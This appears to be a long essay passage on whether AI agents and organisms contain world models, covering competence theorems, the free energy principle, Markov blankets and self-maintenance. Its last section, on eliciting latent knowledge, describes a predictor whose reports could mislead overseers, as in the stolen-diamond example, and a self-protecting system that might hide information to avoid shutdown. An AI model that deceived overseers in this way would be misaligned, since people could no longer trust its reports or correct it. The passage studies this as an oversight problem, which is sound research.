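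The third complaint identifies a real difference between the two objectives. If all eight attempts at a task earn the same reward, each is exactly average, and training does not change the model in response to any of them, however much they revealed about the software. CWM's developers discarded such attempts. Expected free energy, by contrast, gives information a value of its own, so the hungry animal that expected equally good results from two policies still had a reason to sniff upwind.

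A model trained for reward may still look for information, since running a diagnostic test often helps it succeed, but Pezzulo and colleagues mean a drive to learn that goes beyond immediate needs. They describe a higher-level model that estimates how informative an environment is likely to be, and link the regulation of exploration to the brain's noradrenaline system, which raises arousal and speeds up learning. In CWM's training, the developers judged which problems would be informative. They measured how often the model solved each problem and later concentrated on those it solved between 10% and 70% of the time, because it learned most from these.

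In 2025, Pezzulo and colleagues wrote that current models cannot choose what to read or direct their own learning. A model with a search engine can now choose what to read when it runs, but models generally still cannot direct their own learning during training. Zhang and colleagues took a step toward this by training models on the outcomes of actions without any reward, but the models did not choose actions for what they might reveal.

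Developers could change this by rewarding information gain, so the difference in kind is between training objectives rather than between organisms and machines. Wen proposes going further and making a language model the world model of an active inference agent, which would choose its actions by expected free energy. That proposal fits poorly with the original argument, because it treats the agent's way of choosing actions as the missing part and relies on a model that learned mostly from text to predict what those actions will do.

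## What success at varied goals implies about an agent's model

An agent that achieves many different goals must distinguish the actions that will work from those that won't. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) formalized this observation in *General agents contain world models*, proving that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of how its environment responds to actions. Their premises concern the environment and the agent's level of success, not its body, how it learned, or its survival.

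### Environment, goal depth and failure rate

The environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state. For example, a robot that pushes a sticky door might get into the next room with probability 0.7. Together, these probabilities make up the transition function, which is the kind of world model that active inference requires. Richens and colleagues use the term "world model" only for an estimate of this function.

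A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must achieve now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also include alternative sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes several steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible agent in the same environment. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. As Richens and colleagues state the theorem, this must hold for every goal up to depth n. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

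√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

For a transition with P = 0.5, the bound works out as follows:

| Goal depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

At a depth of 11, the guarantee is weak even for the better agent, whose estimate of a true probability of 0.5 could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. For the worse agent, the guarantee rules out no estimate, because an estimate of that probability can't be off by more than 0.5 anyway. But an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001 must still contain quite an accurate model.

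Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the largest error at a depth of 1,001 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.0015. This is more than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

### How an agent's choices reveal its model

The proof relies on offering the agent two incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. Suppose an experimenter wants to find the door's 0.7 probability of opening from the robot's behaviour alone. Both goals require the robot to push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt. The robot achieves one goal if the door opens at most k times and the other if it opens more than k times. It must begin by turning left for the "at most" goal and right for the "more than" goal, so its first move reveals its choice.

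| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

As the experimenter raises k, an optimal robot switches from turning right to turning left when k reaches 7. The paper's algorithm subtracts a half from 7 and divides by the 10 attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.65. A robot with δ = 0.1 would switch at the same point, because picking the less likely goal at 6 or 7 would reduce its chance of success by far more than a tenth. If δ were 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. More attempts give a finer estimate, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

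The experimenter recovers a model of interventions, because the robot itself has to push the door. Suppose an agent learned from the log of animals that walked upwind only after smelling food, and took the log at face value. It would choose badly when it had smelled nothing. If this mistake affected its success on the goals in the proof, the agent would fail the competence condition.

Even this model may omit some causal knowledge. Suppose someone can only turn the power to a whole building on or off, and one of two lamps inside controls the other. They could predict perfectly what each action will do to both lamps without knowing which lamp controls the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment and still lack this kind of knowledge. An agent that also had to adapt to changes in the environment, such as new wiring, would need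 it. Richens and Tom Everitt had proved in 2024 that agents able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

Richens and colleagues proved a separate theorem about myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next state. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

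A robot that has to get through one of two doors on its next move only needs to know which is more likely to open. It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01. The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

Pretraining resembles the myopic case, since the loss at each position scores only the prediction of the next token. But that loss depends on the probability the model gave the token, not just on which token it ranked first. Suppose that in some context the next word is "open" 70% of the time and "shut" 30% of the time. A model that gives "open" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 nats, while one that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76, although both rank "open" first. Training therefore pushes a language model to learn the probabilities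 that a myopic agent can do without.

However, these probabilities describe how recorded text continues, not what would happen if somebody acted. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) warns that a predictor of observed outcomes "is not automatically an interventional world model". Such a predictor may still learn something about interventions because, as Zhu notes, predicting the next token sometimes means predicting what an action did.

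The theorem about long goals doesn't cover pretraining either, because the network isn't yet pursuing goals. So neither theorem shows what a language model learns from text, and the experiments on networks trained on Othello moves and taxi routes are better evidence. The theorem about myopic agents also shows only that such agents don't need a model, not that they lack one. Agentic fine-tuning is closer to the theorem about long goals, since it rewards a model for the outcome of many steps.

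### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount, then tried to recover the transition function from the agents' choices.

With simpler goals than those in the main proof, an agent has to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. In the door example, three openings in a row have a probability of 0.343 and a single failure has a probability of 0.3, so an optimal robot would aim for the three openings. Four openings in a row have a probability of only 0.24, so it would choose the single failure over them. An experimenter could infer from these two choices that the door opens with a probability between 0.68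 and 0.72.

The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of the agents.

| Steps of experience | Longest goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experience greatly reduced the error. Longer goals helped at first but made little difference beyond a depth of 50, presumably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. The method still gave a low average error even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the theorem's guarantee worthless.

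But these agents had explicit models and planned with them. The recovery method used only their choices, so the experiment tests the method fairly. However, the experiment can't show that an agent built without a model will acquire one.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, including Richens, (2026) studied agents that were built without a model and learned only Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. For a single goal, very different environments can produce the same Q-values. In a maze where each extra step multiplies the value of the exit by 0.9, every square three steps from the exit is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. An agent could know that an action leads to a square with this value without knowing which square. It can tell these squares apart using Q-values for goals in other parts of the maze, because the squares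 are different distances from those goals.

Letcher and colleagues searched for the transition function that best fitted an agent's Q-values across all its goals. In a small world of four rooms, they recovered the function almost perfectly from one goal when the outcomes of actions were certain, from four when wind disturbed the agent's movements, and from 20 when the agent could be teleported at random. They also trained an agent to move a simulated arm to four target positions. The model they extracted from it was accurate enough to train a new controller to reach particular speeds, although the original agent had trained only on positions. Agents that performed better contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

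These results are better evidence that agents acquire models without being designed to have them. But the method requires access to the agent's Q-values and rewards, whereas Richens and colleagues needed only its choices.

### Where the theorem may not apply

The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent sees the complete state and can get from any state to any other. Real environments often violate these conditions. Probabilities can change, as when an electrician rewires the lamps, and part of the state can be hidden, as when a programmer doesn't know what another program is doing. Assuming that the agent can always return to an earlier state also rules out irreversible events, such as breaking a cup. The method finds a probability by having the agent attempt the same thing many times, and the agent can't repeatedly break the same cup.

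Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do, provided that δ is below 0.5. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin every time, so its choices would reveal nothing. He also proved that the simpler goals, with runs of successes or failures, are enough to guarantee an accurate model.

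Cifuentes's extension to agents that can't see the full state is less useful than it sounds. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that can't tell where it is can still achieve them by wandering at random until it reaches the right place. It needs the transition probability only to choose its first move. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if the goals had deadlines. The result can also fail if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state. If every state looks the same, for example, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about how the states change. This matters for language model agents, which usually have to infer the state of their surroundings from text or images alone.

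The competence condition is also very demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any δ below 1, a suboptimal agent that chooses only by its goal and current state will break the bound on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent with 95% of the best possible chance at one sub-goal has only 0.6% of the best chance at a goal that repeats it 100 times.

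Lu and colleagues argue that real agents know some parts of the world better than others, and that one weak spot can invalidate a guarantee even if that spot is irrelevant to most tasks. A web agent may need to be right about the login page but not about pages it never visits. They therefore test one transition at a time, and guarantee an accurate estimate of its probability if the agent does well on goals that depend on it. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, their bound on the error is 0.08 at a depth of 11, compared with 0.24 for the original bound. At a depth of 1,001 it is 0.03, slightly worse than the original, because part of the new bound doesn't shrink as goals get longer. Their procedure also needs the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a known environment but can't reveal what an agent knows about an unknown one.

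A language model's success rate on long tasks therefore can't be plugged into the formula. METR's time horizons don't measure goal depth or the agent's worst performance relative to the best possible agent. The good average results in the 20-state environment suggest that perfect consistency may not be necessary in practice, but no theorem yet guarantees this for the environments language models work in.

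### Containing a model and using it

The conference version of the paper was titled *General agents need world models* (2025), but "contain", the verb in the other title, describes the result better. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a model. They do not prove that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense.

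Suppose an engineer who knew the door well gave the robot a table listing the correct first move for every value of k. The robot would switch at 7 and an experimenter would recover 0.65, although the robot had only looked up an answer. The table would contain the information about the door, but the robot would not calculate with it. Researchers would have to examine and edit the robot's internal activity to find out whether it did more than look up answers.

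Such a table would be enormous for a large environment, so a successful agent probably chooses actions by some more compact method. That is a reason to expect the agent to compute with a model, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

### Competence without a stake in survival

Richens and colleagues present their result as support for active inference, which assumes that agents have world models. With their theorem, a researcher can derive the model from competence, which is measurable. This helps explain why animals that can do many things need to predict the effects of their actions. But the same reasoning applies to any equally competent machine, so active inference researchers can't accept it for animals and reject it for language model agents merely because of how the agents learned.

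Action matters in the theorem as evidence, because an experimenter finds out what the agent's policy contains by giving it different goals and observing what it does. The agent need not have learned by acting. Even one that learned entirely by imitation would have to contain a model if it met the competence condition. This supports the reply to the claim about causes, namely that a learner can find out what actions do from someone else's interventions.

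The proof does not depend on self-maintenance. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so if death were one of the states, the agent would have to be able to come back to life. Richens and colleagues mention death only when they speculate about evolution. They suggest that an animal that might die if it failed would need to succeed at unfamiliar tasks on the first attempt, and would therefore need a model. The need to survive may explain why animals became competent, just as rewards may explain why a trained program did.

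The theorem fits machines better than organisms because it describes an agent that will pursue any goal it receives, including opening a door at most seven times in ten. A rat has its own needs, and it would be hard to get it to pursue most of the goals in the proof. An agent that accepts goals from outside is much easier to test for a world model, although critics of language models regard such goals as a deficiency.

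## Persistence as a test for having a model

The theorems about competence give grounds for inferring a model from what an agent can achieve. Active inference researchers also have an older and broader argument, in which they infer a model from a system's continued existence. This argument supports the persistence criterion, the proposal that a system has a model, or knowledge, because it maintains itself in a changing environment. By that criterion, a bacterium could know something about its surroundings while a language model that answers chemistry questions correctly knows no chemistry.

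### From persistence to inference

The argument is the free energy principle, and the version in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (Friston, Wiese and Hobson, 2020) has four main steps.

Friston and colleagues begin by defining a "thing" as whatever has internal states and a Markov blanket, the boundary between those states and external states.

Next, they assume that the thing has measurable characteristics for some time. Its states keep returning to a limited set, and an observer who watched for long enough could record how often it occupies each one. That record gives a probability p(x) for each state x, and therefore a surprisal, I(x) = −ln p(x). The average change in the thing's state then has the form

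f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇I(x)

where ∇I points in the direction in which surprisal rises fastest. The term with Γ, which reflects the strength of random disturbances, carries the thing back towards its usual states. The term with Q moves it between states of equal probability, like a marble circling the inside of a bowl at a constant height.

A cup of tea at room temperature illustrates how little this requires. Suppose draughts make its temperature vary around the room's temperature, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. When the tea is 0.2 degrees above room temperature, its surprisal is 2 nats above the minimum. When it cools to 0.1 degrees above, the excess falls to 0.5 nats. Just by cooling, the tea has moved down the surprisal gradient, as the equation requires. States with low surprisal are by definition the ones a thing usually occupies, so the equation amounts to a precise statement that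 things tend to return to their usual states.

The third step links internal states to external states. Each blanket state corresponds to an average internal state and to a probability distribution over external states. If different blanket states correspond to different internal averages, an observer can pair each internal average with a distribution. For example, suppose that when the surface of a thick stone wall is warm, its core averages 20 degrees and the sun is out with probability 0.9. The observer can then treat a core temperature of 20 degrees as encoding the belief that the sun is out with probability 0.9.

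Finally, Friston and colleagues put this belief into the formula for free energy. When the internal state is at its average, the belief is the correct posterior by construction, so free energy equals surprisal. Anything that reduces one also reduces the other, and the thing's behaviour looks like inference.

| Step | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The variables divide into an inside, an outside and a Markov blanket | The thing is distinct from its surroundings |
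| Characteristic range | The thing keeps returning to a limited set of states, with stable probabilities | On average, its states move towards lower surprisal |
| Tracking | Different blanket states go with different average internal states | An observer can pair internal states with probabilities of external ones |
| Inference | Those probabilities count as the thing's beliefs | An observer can describe its behaviour as minimising free energy |

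Friston and colleagues word most of this carefully, writing that internal and active states "look as if" they are trying to minimise surprisal. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, calls the principle a descriptive equivalence, and de Vries adds that even the description holds only "under suitable assumptions". The argument against language models needs more than a description, because the first premise of *Generating meaning* is that living things have generative models that control their behaviour. The wording shifts from "can be described as" to "has" between the third and fourth steps, where a pairing that an observer could draw up is treated as a belief that the thing holds. The mathematics does not require this shift, since an observer can infer the weather from the wall's core even though the wall does not use that information.

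### Statistical boundaries and real ones

Jelle Bruineberg, Krzysztof Dołęga, Joe Dewhurst and Manuel Baltieri object to the first step in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021). Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a property of the variables in a statistical model. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets" and distinguish them from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between an organism and its world. They argue that the mathematics establishes only Pearl blankets, and that Friston blankets require further philosophical assumptions.

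Suppose a heating engineer models a house with three variables: the temperatures outdoors, in the walls and indoors. In this model, heat passes from outdoors through the walls to the rooms, so the wall temperature is a Markov blanket around the indoor temperature. If the engineer adds sunshine, which warms the air outside and also enters through the windows, the wall temperature no longer separates the indoor temperature from the outdoor temperature. Only the engineer's choice of variables has changed, not the house, so the blanket can't simply be a part of the house.

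One reply, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), accepts much of this and distinguishes "being" a model from "having" one. A simple mechanism can be a model of its environment from an observer's point of view, whereas a brain is better described as having a model that it uses for inference. Having a model may explain further abilities, such as imagining what would happen if things were different. According to the reply, scientists can justify saying that a system has a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions.

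That standard is sensible, but it no longer tests for persistence. The causal edits to the Othello and taxi networks met the standard because researchers predicted which moves or turns a network would choose after an edit and then checked. The test did not depend on whether the network did anything to keep itself in existence.

Possati defends the principle, but his work shows how little having a Markov blanket implies. He applies the principle to product design and treats the wall, rim and handle of a cup as its Markov blanket. He holds that the cup's blanket and its user's are different kinds of boundary. Since conditional independence defines both blankets, the difference must come from something else.

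### How few systems meet the conditions

Accepting statistical boundaries leaves open which systems have them. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined some of the simplest systems to which the principle might apply. In these systems, each influence is weak and proportional to its cause, and random noise disturbs every variable. They found that the principle's conditions hold for only a very narrow range of such systems.

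One difficulty is that all influence between a system and its environment may pass through its sensory and active states without those states forming a Markov blanket, because both sides can retain effects of their past interactions. For example, two people talking through a closed door affect each other only through the sound at the door. But their thoughts aren't statistically independent given the sound at this moment, because both remember what they said a minute ago.

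The derivation also requires that the circulating part of the motion, the part with Q, not link external states to the others. To meet this condition in their simplest approximation, Aguilera and colleagues had to remove the direct effects of active states on the environment and of sensory states on internal states. They also had to make the remaining influences between the parts equally strong in both directions. Organisms rarely interact with their surroundings so evenly, since a lizard's eye, for example, responds to the sun without affecting it.

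Their other main finding applies even to systems that meet these conditions. The derivation describes an average over many possible histories that share the same boundary state, and an individual system may behave differently. In one of their examples, a system spirals in towards a resting point while the average suggests that it is moving away. Aguilera and colleagues compare this with saying that a population's behaviour maximises its reproductive success on average, which reveals little about what one animal will do next. In their simplest approximation, the averaged equation describes the real system only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it. This is awkward for critics who use the theory to argue that passive observers lack grounded world models.

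Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that these results are mathematically correct but denies that they are fatal. He proposes assigning probabilities to whole paths through time instead of to states at one moment. In the door example, that would mean considering everything the two people had heard through the door, which would partly solve the problem of memory. He offers this as a conjecture that later mathematical work might confirm.

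However, he concedes in his defence that the principle is of little interest when applied to linear systems, which on average just settle at a fixed point, as the tea does. He says it becomes informative for systems that follow a changing target. If so, persistence is not what makes it worthwhile to describe a thing as a modeller. The tea persists as well as anything, but it has no complicated way of tracking its surroundings.

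### A governor that infers and a thermostat that believes

James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. Gears connect the engine to a vertical spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage begins to close the steam valve. The engine then slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. In the 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can control something well without representing it or computing anything.

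Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, derived the same behaviour from active inference. They wrote a generative model in which the angle of the arms, ψ, is a noisy observation of a hidden state of the engine, and in which the hidden state tends towards a set angle, ψ₀. Free energy is high if the observed angle differs from the estimated hidden state, or if the estimate strays from its expected course. They assumed that the hidden state returns to ψ₀ very quickly, so the estimate settles there. The action that reduces free energy then changes at a rate proportional to

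−π(ψ − ψ₀)

where π is the precision of the observation, meaning the inverse of its variance. They set π to k/I, where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia and k is a constant of the machine. With one more constant chosen to match, the result is the textbook equation for the engine near its steady speed.

In this description, the "uncertainty" of the governor's observations is proportional to how hard it is to speed up or slow down a flywheel. An engineer who took the governor apart would find no estimate of uncertainty inside. Baltieri and colleagues therefore call it a category mistake to look for the generative model in the governor, because the model belongs to the scientist who uses it to describe the machine. They add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

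Their example shows that a system can fit the mathematics without having an internal model. They would like to extend this lesson to brains and regard generative models in general as tools for an observer. The governor example alone can't establish that, because a brain might contain structures that correspond to a scientist's model even though a governor does not. Neuroscientists would have to look for such structures, as researchers did in the taxi network.

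A related idea has a longer history in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only regulators that are no more complicated than they need to be. They prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, but in their version the model depends on an observer.

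The observer first decides which joint states of the agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good states that the two never leave once they are in it. The observer can then attribute to the agent, in each of its states, the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every possibility that the old belief and the evidence leave open. It may also include possibilities they rule out, as if the agent had forgotten something.

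A thermostat makes this concrete. Suppose a room warms by one degree per minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree per minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 21 degrees or more, turns it on at 19 or less, and otherwise leaves it alone. The largest set of states that the room and thermostat never leave gives these beliefs:

| Heater | Belief if 19–21 degrees counts as good | Belief if 18–22 degrees counts as good |
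|---|---|---|
| On | The room is at 19 or 20 | The room is at 18, 19, 20 or 21 |
| Off | The room is at 20 or 21 | The room is at 19, 20, 21 or 22 |

Both columns describe the same thermostat, and only the observer's standard differs. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, both sets of beliefs stay true indefinitely, but the first column's are more precise.

The theorem also applies to an agent that regulates itself, such as an animal that keeps its temperature steady, and the model attributed to the agent is still of its environment. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good states could be all those in which the system still exists. With that choice, the theorem comes very close to the persistence criterion, because it implies that an observer can interpret anything that keeps itself in existence as having a model of its surroundings.

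Virgo and colleagues' theorem establishes that persistence guarantees some model, but that model may be too trivial to count as knowledge. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so the observer attributes the same belief to it whatever happens. They contrast this with the model of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They explain the difference by how closely an agent's internal state and its environment depend on each other, but leave measuring this dependence to later work. They also say they do not know whether their theorem has a precise relation to the free energy principle.

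### Persisting like a flame or like a cell

Critics who put life first would require more than persistence. In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), the philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that the free energy principle fits things that stay much the same, whereas an organism exists only by continually replacing its own material. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) cite her book in *A Matter of Time* to support the view that such formalisms can't identify which systems produce their own boundaries. They observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in stable or recurrent ways. But a thermostat's user chooses its target temperature, while a cell regenerates the parts it needs to survive.

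Friston and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2020, when they discussed creatures that go through metamorphosis. They replied that a creature is never outside its characteristic set of states, because it only moves between more and less likely ones. They added that their formulation can in principle accommodate slow changes to the set itself. This reply allows for metamorphosis, but if nothing a creature does could take it outside its characteristic states, remaining within them can't be evidence that it has a model.

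Nave's side of the dispute therefore has the better account of what is special about organisms. It replaces persistence with self-maintenance, which excludes the tea, the wall and the cup, as well as every current AI system. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) classify agents built on language models as "agentic", meaning they give an impression of agency. They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which currently include arguably only organisms.

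Those conclusions are about agency, though, and a system might have knowledge without being an agent in this demanding sense. Gardner and Baulin themselves describe a neural network's weights as a convenient representation of a system's "knowledge base" and learned world model. A life-first critic who denies that a network knows anything needs a separate argument, because representing a fact is different from caring about it.

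### Five test cases

The persistence criterion conflates three properties a system may have: it maintains itself, it carries information that somebody could recover, and it uses that information, so its behavior depends on it. Five examples show the differences between these properties.

| System | Maintains itself | Carries recoverable information | Uses that information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes, by rebuilding its own parts | Yes, its chemistry reflects recent food levels | Yes, to control its swimming |
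| Watt governor | No | Yes, the angle of its arms reflects the engine's speed | Yes, the angle controls the valve |
| Book | No | Yes, to someone who can read it | No |
| Checkpoint on a disk | No | Yes, to someone who runs or probes it | No |
| Same checkpoint running as an agent | No, in normal use | Yes | Yes, its predictions and actions depend on it |

Merely lasting a long time can't be the test for having a model. A book may survive on a shelf for centuries, while a bacterium may live for less than an hour before it divides, so that test would favour the book. If the test is self-maintenance instead, only the bacterium passes, but the critic then has to say that an agent that finds and repairs a fault in a program has no model of the program.

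An agent helps keep itself running in small ways. For example, it might restart a crashed process or delete files before a disk fills up. But people supply its electricity and hardware and decide when to stop it, so its existence depends far more on them than on its own actions.

The governor shows why the last column needs to be read with caution. It uses information about only one quantity, and it always responds in the same way. Most people would hesitate to say that it knows how fast the engine is running. Using information can't be enough for knowledge in any rich sense, and the earlier experiments suggest what else to look for, such as whether a system represents many different facts and can combine them to deal with unfamiliar situations.

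Loading a checkpoint from disk puts its information to use but doesn't change it. A person who speaks French still knows French while asleep, so knowledge doesn't have to be in use all the time. The comparison fits the book less well, because a reader has to supply the understanding of language and the reasoning. A checkpoint needs a program to run it, but the same simple program could run a checkpoint that contained no knowledge, so most of what lets the system answer a question is in the weights.

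### Two identical checkpoints

Suppose a developer makes two identical copies of a checkpoint. Copy A runs on an ordinary server. Copy B runs inside a system that keeps itself running by detecting failing disks, moving B to new machines, and selling translations to pay for electricity. Someone asks each copy at what temperature water boils on top of Mont Blanc.

Given the same input and settings, both copies compute the same probability for every token. A probe trained on one copy's activations would work equally well on the other's, and the same edit would change both copies' answers in the same way. The copies store the same information, but according to the persistence criterion, B might know the boiling point while A does not. The criterion would also imply that if the protective system failed at noon, B would immediately lose all its knowledge of chemistry, even though no chemistry test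 could detect the loss.

Defenders could answer that identical objects sometimes differ in important respects because of their origins, as a perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of meaning also depends on history, since training must have selected an internal state for the information it carries. But A and B have the same history up to the moment of copying and differ only in their current surroundings, so an account based on how a state came about treats them alike.

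Another possible answer is that the knower is the whole system around B, including its sensors, logs and backup programs. That system may well have information that A's server lacks, such as which disk is about to fail. But this information can be found in the logs or in the text that B receives, and it does not affect what either copy can contribute about the boiling point of water.

The best defence of the criterion is that persistence helps to explain how organisms acquired their models and why those models stay accurate. Ancestors whose senses misled them about food or danger left fewer descendants, and an animal that fails to notice a change in its surroundings may die. A fixed checkpoint faces no such correction. If B's system has to buy electricity, staying wrong about the price would threaten its survival, so it may retrain B on recent data. A year later, B might give current prices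 while A still gives last year's.

This advantage gives people a reason to trust a self-maintaining system's model of the things it depends on. But by then the two copies have different weights, and testing their predictions would reveal the difference without any reference to survival. The pressure also applies only to beliefs that affect the system's survival. B's system could hold false beliefs about medieval history indefinitely and still make every payment. Developers could also keep A's model accurate by retraining it every month, just as editors revise an encyclopaedia, which does not maintain itself.

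Explaining how an accurate model arose is different from saying what it is to have one. A coastal chart may be accurate because a surveyor measured the coast and stay accurate because an agency updates it, but its accuracy consists in matching the coast. Similarly, the need to survive can explain why an animal's model is good without being part of what makes it a model.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

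The definition matters in practice for the AI safety problem of how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research organisation, described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021).

In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera there will show. A thief might steal the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera. If the system's internal states represent the theft and the picture, it could use them to predict correctly that the footage will look normal. Anyone watching the footage would think the diamond was safe.

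Developers could train a "reporter", an additional program that reads the system's internal states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can only reward correct answers in cases that people can check. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the system represents will give the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe, so training could produce either. When the thief uses the picture, the first reporter would answer that the diamond is gone, and the second would answer that it is still there.

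The problem of eliciting latent knowledge would remain even if only self-maintaining systems could know anything and a checkpoint therefore had no latent knowledge. The system's internal states would still carry information about the diamond's theft, and that information would still affect its predictions. For example, it might predict that the footage will show an empty stand if a guard takes the picture away. Developers would still want to recover this information, even if they called it "latent information" instead of "latent knowledge", and would still have trouble telling the two reporters apart.

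The criterion would also make the problem depend on irrelevant details. Under it, moving the checkpoint into a system that protects its own operation would give the checkpoint knowledge to elicit, even though the same reporter, reading the same internal states, would give the same answers as before. Self-protection could still matter because such a system might have an incentive to hide information if an honest answer would lead people to shut it down, but that worry presupposes that the system has information to hide.

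The view that models belong to an observer's interpretation poses a harder problem for elicitation. Virgo and colleagues write that it makes little sense to ask which interpretation of a system is correct, except in relation to something external such as its designer's intention. Christiano and colleagues need a reporter that gives the right translation, but on this view there may be several right translations.

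The thermostat example suggests that this is less damaging than it sounds. An observer could attribute either precise or vague beliefs to the thermostat, and both sets were true of the room. Virgo and colleagues also regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real properties of the system. An owner needs only a reading that is reliable about the diamond, including when the camera misleads people, rather than the only correct reading of every internal state. Finding such a reading is difficult, and evidence that the system can be described as a modeller helps little, because a doorstop can be described that way too.

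### Defining knowledge by its role in action

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, looked for a better definition in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts from 2021. He wanted to tell when knowledge is building up inside a physical system, including an AI system whose workings nobody understands.

One candidate definition of knowledge was mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. Flint rejected it as a complete definition because it is too broad. An ordinary object that light falls on may carry a lot of information about its surroundings, as the stone wall does about the weather, without knowing anything.

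Under another candidate definition, a system accumulates knowledge, roughly, when what builds up inside it leads to effective action. This would exclude the wall. But Flint found a counterexample to this definition too, in which a ship charts a coastline and sinks before anyone uses the chart. The crew seem to have gained knowledge of the coast even though no action resulted from it.

Like the persistence criterion, the second proposal ties knowledge to what a system does, but the action can serve any goal. The agent that corrects a shop's tax calculation uses what it has found out about the program, and it doesn't matter that the accounts have nothing to do with its survival. The proposal favors neither copy in the Mont Blanc example, because both could guide a climber's cooking equally well.

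The ship does show that the definition can't require action to take place. It could instead count a state as knowledge if the state would guide successful action when somebody needed it. That would include the lost chart and the checkpoint on a disk, but also the book and perhaps hours of raw camera footage from which an analyst could eventually work out who stole the diamond. To exclude the book and the footage, the definition would have to limit how much of the work the user may do, and it isn't obvious where to set the limit.

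For the vault, a narrower version is more useful because the developers want the information that the system relies on. Old footage on a disk might show the thief's sleeve, but if the system never uses that footage, deleting it would not change the system's predictions. If the developers instead edited the internal state that represents the theft so that it represented the diamond as still in place, the system should no longer predict an empty stand when the guard takes the picture away. They could run that test on a checkpoint that had never done anything to keep itself in existence.
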